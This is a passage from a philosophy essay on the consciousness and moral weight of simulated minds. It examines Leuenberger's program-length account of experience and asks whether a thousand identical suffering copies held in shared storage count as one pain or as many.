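2. It finds the philosopher's mind in that history.
3. It works out from the physical events there what the mind is computing.
4. It works out the experience from that computation.

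If the shortest program is *K* bits long, the probability is roughly 2⁻ᴷ, so each extra bit halves it. Leuenberger thinks the biggest difference between a brain and a simulation comes from part 3. In a brain, the movements of electric charge are already close to a description of what the neurons are doing, whereas in a simulation the program also has to interpret layers of software. If this took only 20 more bits, the philosopher would be about a million times more likely to be the original, and he should take the money.

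Leuenberger then treats these numbers as amounts of consciousness. If one place has a thousand people and another has ten, you are a hundred times more likely to be in the larger group, which also has a hundred times as much consciousness. He concludes that a realistic simulation on a digital computer would be far less conscious than a brain, though one on neuromorphic hardware might be more conscious.

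He does not discuss compression, but on his view each bit that decoding added to the program would halve the amount of experience. If decoding run lengths added 100 bits, the simulated person would have about 10³⁰ times less experience than with one cell per neuron. Ten extra bits would be enough to cancel the effect of running a thousand copies. Other theorists might use a decoder's length only to decide whether a machine runs a program at all.

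That makes the proposal very sensitive to details that seem irrelevant. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. Leuenberger requires the language to belong to a very simple computer, but more than one language meets that requirement. The penalty for compression might also be smaller than 100 bits if the computer already contained a routine for unpacking the list, because the shortest program could use that routine instead of including its own.

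The probability of being the copy also does not establish how much the copy experiences. The philosopher may have good reason to think he is the original, but it does not follow that the copy would feel less under torture. Leuenberger prefers to speak of amounts so that his account does not imply there could be people who believe they are conscious and are not. Yet he accepts that someone with an extremely small amount would be a philosophical zombie in practice, so his account still allows for such people.

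### A thousand copies in pain

Suppose that a company runs a thousand identical copies of a woman in severe pain, each on its own machine, and then moves them all to shared storage. The number of pains depends on what one counts:

| Stage | Identical experiences count once | Each separate run counts | Each labelled person counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each copy has its own machine | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
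| The program stores and updates them once | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One copy receives a different input and splits off | 2 | 2 | 1,000 |
| Every copy has a different input | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If each separate run counts, as Bostrom thinks, shared storage reduces the suffering to a thousandth, although the company's records would still list a thousand women in pain and, if the copies later split, each would remember the whole ordeal. If identical experiences count once, there was only one pain to begin with, and shared storage saves only memory and computing time. If each labelled person counts, shared storage does not reduce the suffering either, but the program with a computer for every real number is a strong reason to reject that way of counting.

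The first two views also disagree about how to help people whose brain states are nearly identical. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy imagine three such people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who are all suffering. If identical experiences count only once, altering their brains until they matched would leave one sufferer instead of three. On some ways of adding up suffering, it could even be right to make one of them suffer more to match the others. If each separate run counts, matching their states would not reduce the number of sufferers until the program merged them.

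Merging happy copies might seem wrong because it could reduce the number of conscious beings. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest there could be a duty not to do this, similar to the duty not to kill. But they also compare a reversible reduction to a general anaesthetic, which few people think is wrong in itself. Shared storage seems closer to the anaesthetic than to killing, because the copies can separate again and carry on with complete memories.

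Kent discusses only lives worth living. He finds a universe with a billion identical Alices less interesting, and less good to have created, than one with a billion different people. That is a reason to want variety among happy lives, but replication futility is harder to accept for pain, because a woman in agony is no better off if someone else's agony is exactly like hers.

Leuenberger's proposal is the most convenient for the company. He says that if simulated minds had a low enough amount of consciousness, we would not need to worry about exploiting them. The company could then make its workers' suffering negligible by using a more complicated storage format, even though the workers would complain just as before. Most people would take this as a reason to doubt the proposal.

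Storing the copies once does not increase the suffering under any of the three ways of counting in the table. A company that was going to run the copies anyway would therefore have a moral reason to share storage, even if it did not know which way of counting was right. But sharing storage would prevent 999 pains only if Duplication is true.
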